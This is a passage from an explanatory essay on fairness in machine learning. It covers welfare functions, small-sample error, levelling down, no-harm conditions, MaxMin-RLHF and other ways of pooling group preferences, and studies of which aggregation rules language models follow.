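Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as statistical evidence of unfairness. For example, if a system rejects 80% of all applicants, there is a 5.5% chance that it will reject all 13 members of a group by luck, so even total rejection would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. If an auditor treats "no significant gap" as a pass, a system will pass most easily for the groups with the least data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures, based on hypothesis tests, that encourage designers to collect more data.

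Small samples distort some welfare functions more than others. Maxmin is prone to error because it uses only the lowest estimate, which may be low because of an unlucky sample rather than a real disadvantage. If ten groups all had a true return of 20, and each estimate had a standard error of 3, the lowest estimate would average about 15.4.

Nash welfare is especially sensitive to small changes when one group's value is near zero. In an example from *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), one group always gets 1, while the other gets 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so Nash welfare is √p. If p is 0.01, the true value is 0.1. But a sample of 100 records from the second group has a 37% chance of containing only zeros, which gives an estimate of 0. The planner needs 299 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the groups can have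 unequal weights, no fixed number of records is enough for every case.

Dividing by each group's best adds another source of error. Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the lowest share shrinks with the square root of the number of records per group, but grows as the smallest possible improvement gets smaller. If that improvement is a tenth as large, the same guarantee needs about 100 times as many records.

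The total can look accurate while the division between groups is wrong. For example, if one group gains 5 units by mistake and the other loses 6, the total falls by only 1. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that errors from limited data can shift a model away from the trade-off the planner chose.

The system also has to find good policies. Kim and colleagues note that when training cannot reach the true best score, they measure a portfolio against the best score their algorithm achieves. If that score is 80% of the true best, a portfolio that reaches 90% of that score guarantees only 72% of the true best.

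Cousins and colleagues give a more complete guarantee. At each step, their learner either marks the step as exploratory or produces a policy whose welfare is meant to be close to the best possible. With high probability, all these policies meet that standard and the number of exploratory steps stays within a limit. But the exploratory steps need not be fair, and the people affected may get no compensation.

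The system also cannot save effort by exploring for one group at a time. In another of Cousins and colleagues' examples, one action gives the first group 1 and the second group 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives each group 2/3. The third is the fairest, but a learner serving only one of the groups would have little reason to keep trying it.

### Equality by making people worse off

All the criteria in the first table favour higher returns in some way. Many fairness rules in machine learning instead favour parity, the smallest possible gap between groups, and by that measure line 4 is no better than having no metro.

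Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is a practical problem. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can first classify more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the designers can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Suppose the system now catches 70% of future cancers among Black patients and 80% among white patients. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70% would achieve parity, but the system would miss 100 more cases among every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

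Philosophers call this levelling down. It happens because designers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies parity. Changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy only slightly, while raising the worse-off group to the other's level requires changing predictions that are more likely to be right. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. In the results they present, parity came partly from improving the figures for one sex and partly from worsening them for the other.

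Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that those results do not show the losses were avoidable. A loss to the better-off group is not levelling down if it helps someone else, as A's loss helps B and C when the city builds line 2 instead of line 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. If a clinic can screen only 100 people, it cannot invite more from one group without inviting fewer from another. Reporting only the gap between groups, as is usual, makes the two cases hard to tell apart, so designers should report each group's results before and after the change.

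Strict egalitarians may accept levelling down because they value equality in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that, on this view, abolishing public housing would be good in one respect, since everyone would have equal access to it. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reject the policy overall.

Any rule that meets the Pareto requirement prevents levelling down. The sum, generalized Gini welfare and leximin all meet it, as do the power means when all returns are above zero. The Lorenz front also contains only Pareto-optimal policies. Plain maxmin gives weaker protection because it ranks policies with the same minimum return as equal.

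A portfolio from Kim and colleagues' algorithm is safe because the algorithm adds only policies that are best for some p. The definition of a portfolio is looser and, at α = 0.9, would allow a line that gave every group 10% less than line 2.

A rule that focuses on the worst-off can still allow levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that if a rule requires the worst-off members of each group to be equally well off, a system may satisfy it by lowering their well-being. Maxmin avoids this because it maximizes the lowest return and does not require equality.

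Recent reinforcement learning systems still use parity. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalise the gap between two groups' average returns, both past and predicted. They tested the penalty in a berry-gathering game where some agents could move only every second turn and a simulated hospital where some patients had impaired mobility. It made outcomes fairer but reduced efficiency.

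Whether such a penalty can level down depends on its size. For a planner who maximises the total return of two groups minus k times the gap,

total − k × gap = (1 + k) × lower return + (1 − k) × higher return

When k is between 0 and 1, this is a generalized Gini formula, apart from its scale, and it rules out levelling down. When k is above 1, the weight on the better-off group becomes negative. At k = 1.5, for example, (20, 10) scores 15 and (9, 9) scores 18, so the planner would choose (9, 9) even though it is worse for both groups.

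### No-harm conditions

A no-harm condition requires that no group do worse than it would under some baseline. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) reward a system for benefiting the decision-maker, benefiting the groups and having a smaller gap between them. They prove that the method meets the no-harm condition under suitable settings.

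Han and colleagues' share-based rule meets the condition if the baseline is one of the available options. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the highest possible minimum is at least zero, and no group can score below the baseline.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as detecting at least 75% of cancers in every group. A minimum gives designers no reason to harm a group that is already above it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group. The baselines also prevent levelling down, but there may be no equal outcome that satisfies all of them.

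In practice, no-harm conditions are hard to meet. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares fairness methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. The table shows how many datasets had each result on new test data.

| Method | Both groups better | Gap narrower, better-off group worse | Both groups worse | Gap wider, worse-off group worse |
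|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to the training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DFR (retrains the network's last layer) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GroupDRO (minimises the worst-off group's error) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg (penalises the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

GroupDRO is a maxmin method, so in theory it should never do worse for the worst-off group than the ordinary model. It did worse on five datasets, which shows how much learning error can weaken a guarantee. DFR improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when the researchers selected the models, but on only two when tested on new data. RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, helped both groups every time, but the average accuracy gap between them still widened on five of the seven datasets.

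Which metro lines pass also depends on the baseline. If the city compares the five lines with having no metro, all of them pass. If line 1 is already running, no replacement passes, just as none could when every group had a veto, so group C has to stay at 4%.

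## Language models and groups that disagree

A company that trains a language model often has to train one model on a large collection of judgments from people who disagree about what makes a good answer. Unlike a city planning a metro, it often doesn't know who its groups are and can't estimate what each option would give them.

### How pooled comparisons favour the larger group

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps:

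1. Train a model to imitate good example answers.
2. Ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices.
3. Train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 1. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is the reward for an answer:

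P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

This assumes that a single reward explains everyone's choices. When groups disagree, the reward model learns the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose a warm answer over a brief one 90% of the time, and the rest come from people who choose the warm answer 10% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing the warm answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which gives it a reward about 1.05 higher than the brief one.

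The third step magnifies this lead. If β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the warm answer about 35,000 times as often as the brief one. The people who like brief answers supplied a fifth of the comparisons, but the trained model almost never gives them a brief answer.

With three or more answers, the largest group's favorite does not always win. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that RLHF corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4, so B wins although most people prefer A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats overriding the majority in this way as a defect. But B is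 nobody's last choice, so a planner worried about minorities might welcome that result.

Pooling also differs from adding up benefits with equal weights. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that comparisons contain too little information to maximise a mixed population's average utility exactly. The outcome of pooling depends on who supplies the comparisons, too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produce an implicit rule for combining preferences, which need not reflect society's.

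### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility result. It sets a minimum on how far a model trained on pooled comparisons falls short, for a given group, of a model trained for that group alone. This minimum is proportional to

ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 for the warm and brief answers. The minimum shortfall is then four times as large for the 20% group as for the 80% group.

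The proof assumes that each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that rewards are linear in a limited set of features of the answer. Even if these assumptions hold, the result does not show that another rule would do better. No single model, including one trained by maxmin, can be best for two groups that want opposite things.

Companies seldom record which group each person belongs to, so the method infers the groups from people's comparisons. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The designer has to choose the number of groups.

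The language model then learns to maximise

min over groups u of E[rᵤ] − β × (distance from the original model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that group's reward.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so they cannot establish which group is worst off. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the group might never again count as worst off. The designer therefore has to set a common zero point. A plain sum does not need one, because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises every policy's total equally.

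Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, using film reviews. Four-fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one-fifth favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maxmin produced short, positive ones.

They then used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 simulate users with different tastes. The clustering sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. The table shows how often a single reward model, trained on pooled comparisons, predicted each group's choices.

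| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a majority of only two to one was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the figures for the two groups. In the last column, the minority's figure comes second.

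| Test | Maxmin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The maxmin model learned from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 column is the right comparison. Maxmin raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points. With only 50 test instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains could be due to chance. Maxmin also did better for both groups in every test, which suggests that their tastes did not conflict sharply.

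### Other ways to combine the groups

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), it gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly, and adjusts for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies the worst-group idea without retraining, by choosing among existing system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

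Others have replaced the minimum with a milder welfare function. Kim and colleagues mention versions of RLHF based on Nash welfare and α-fairness, but object that each fixes one function in advance. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a related family that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

A(r) = (1/α) log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)) / n]

This approaches the average as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α falls to minus infinity. For rewards of 1 and 3, it gives 2 at α = 0 and about 1.57 at α = −1. Unlike a power mean, it also works with negative rewards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) also lets each group have its own rule for combining several objectives, and includes MaxMin-RLHF as a limiting case.

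Srewa and colleagues' method adjusts the groups' weights during training. Each weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of the group's past rewards, so a group averaging 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group averaging 0.8. They compared this method with the plain average and the minimum of the groups' rewards on three models of 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters. Questions came from GlobalQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions asked in many countries, and OpinionQA, which covers demographic groups in the United States. In the main task, the model gave one set of probabilities for the possible answers, and each group's reward measured how closely these matched the group's own.

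On GlobalQA, the adaptive weights produced the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.861 and the lowest-scoring country got 0.843. The minimum rule did worse than the adaptive weights even for the worst-off group, possibly because each step leaves out useful feedback from every other group.

The OpinionQA results were more mixed. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, the minimum rule gave the worst-off group slightly more (0.294 against 0.285) but had a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499). When Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, predicted the probabilities, the minimum rule had the higher average (0.823 against 0.780).

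*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (2025) also found that adaptive weights helped the worst-served groups without lowering overall performance. But Srewa and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and used another model's predictions of each group's answers as the target. The small gap between the worst-served country and the average suggests that one set of probabilities could suit all the countries fairly well, so groups that want opposite answers would be a harder test.

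A different approach treats training as an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no rival answer would beat the pick on average in a vote. Nash Learning from Human Feedback applies this idea to whole policies. It is named after John Nash's work on games and does not maximise Nash welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that Nash Learning from Human Feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, but the method offers a minority little protection. If 60% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery always selects that answer.

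*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) changes the lottery to help the worst-served group and uses it to choose among finished models. Groups often prefer different models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular with non-English groups than Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall. Mixing several models raised the worst-served group's win rate on new votes and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups.

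### Small groups with extreme tastes

Maxmin can give a tiny group control over everyone's model. Suppose 99% of users rate a frank style 8 and a guarded style 3, while the other 1% rate the frank style 2 and the guarded style 3. Maxmin selects the guarded style, which lowers the average rating from 7.94 to 3. It would give the same priority to a group that wanted hateful answers, because the formula doesn't take into account whether a preference is reasonable.

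A defender of the rule can exclude harmful answers before applying it, or use a milder rule such as Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores. Nash welfare would favor the frank style even if the two groups counted equally, since its product is 16 and the other style's is 9. In practice, clustering may cause the opposite problem. A designer who looks for two groups among thousands of users could easily merge the 1% into a larger group, and their preferences would then hardly count.

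### Why train one model for everyone?

A more basic objection is that a language model, unlike a metro line, can treat each user differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for a model: to present the range of reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), to adopt whatever perspective it is asked to (steerable pluralism), and to give different answers in the proportions found in a population (distributional pluralism).

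Steering is the most direct way to handle conflict between groups. The method in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) lets users set the priority of competing objectives when they use the model. People who like brief answers can then have them without affecting people who like warm ones, and the company doesn't need a welfare function to decide between the two groups. *MPO* (2025) instead reaches a compromise by mixing existing models, which takes less computation.

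Personalised training can still favour the majority. A common training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this can bias the model towards majority preferences. Users can also choose settings that harm others. The paper on steerable models warns that users could lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommends testing the settings and restricting them where needed. Those restrictions apply to everyone, so groups that disagree about them still need a common rule.

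Steering also fails when several people need one answer, such as two friends who ask where to eat together or a council that asks for a budget.

### Which rule the models follow

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to recommend one of five options that two users had rated. In one case, one user rated option C at 1 and the other rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4, so C had the highest sum and D the highest minimum. GPT and Qwen chose C, while Claude chose D.

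The table shows how often each model chose the option with the highest sum, in 600 such conflicts with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. Nearly all the other choices matched maxmin. In the "delegated" columns, the users told the model to choose a reasonable way to combine their preferences.

| Model | Invented, no instruction | Invented, delegated | Films, no instruction | Films, delegated |
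|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so they could do the arithmetic. Without that instruction, none followed one rule consistently. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases.

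Given no instructions, the models recommended an option more than 93% of the time, usually without first asking the users how to weigh their preferences. When the users added a single sentence to the prompt saying that they wanted to decide this themselves, the models almost always explained which option each approach would select and asked which to use.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models a longer task. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 smaller models, and the researchers counted each assignment as a benefit to the model that received it. They measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost and equality as one minus the Gini coefficient. The table compares some of the models with two simple rules.

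| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: choose among those with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.415 | 44.3 |

The figures only partly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models are strongly utilitarian by default. Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model, achieved just 57% of the efficiency of the simple rule based on returns. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both measures. Much of the inequality may therefore reflect poor decisions rather than a preference for total benefit. Shi and colleagues also found that some leading models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

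Changes to the prompt could raise or lower the models' equality scores. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.45. In a test of ten models, threatening penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.3. Presenting fairness as a value in itself raised equality by only 0.02.

The form of the question can matter even more. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly, using problems from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe, and compared the models' answers with those of the people in that study. In one problem, 33% of people had proposed the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. But when given a short list of options that included it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5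 Sonnet chose it more than 80% of the time. The models' explanations suggest that they rarely proposed it because they tended to hand out goods one by one to whoever valued them most, a procedure that seldom leads to equality.

A medical study seems to point the other way. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases and found that all of them favoured "justice" over patient benefit, autonomy and avoiding harm. Within justice, the models most often chose options labelled as equal distribution. But this label covered doubts about giving a very expensive treatment a disproportionate share of a limited budget, which someone who wanted to maximise total health might share.

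Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' odds of choosing patient autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual as the decision-maker instead of a committee. The cases differed in other ways too, so the decision-maker may not explain the whole difference.

Models can also pick up a rule by watching others. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models by having eight agents, split into two arbitrarily named groups, divide points over ten rounds. Favouritism almost disappeared when the agents had seen their own group treat both groups equally. When they had seen their group favour the other one, they favoured it too.

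Training models on human judgments has not yet solved the problem. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models whether they would accept a given share of some goods, and compared the answers with those of 150 people. The models matched individual people's answers only 55% to 67% of the time, with the newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, at 61%. They then trained two smaller models on the human answers. These two mostly learned to give the most common answer and did not reproduce the range of views, so people in the minority again had little influence on the result.
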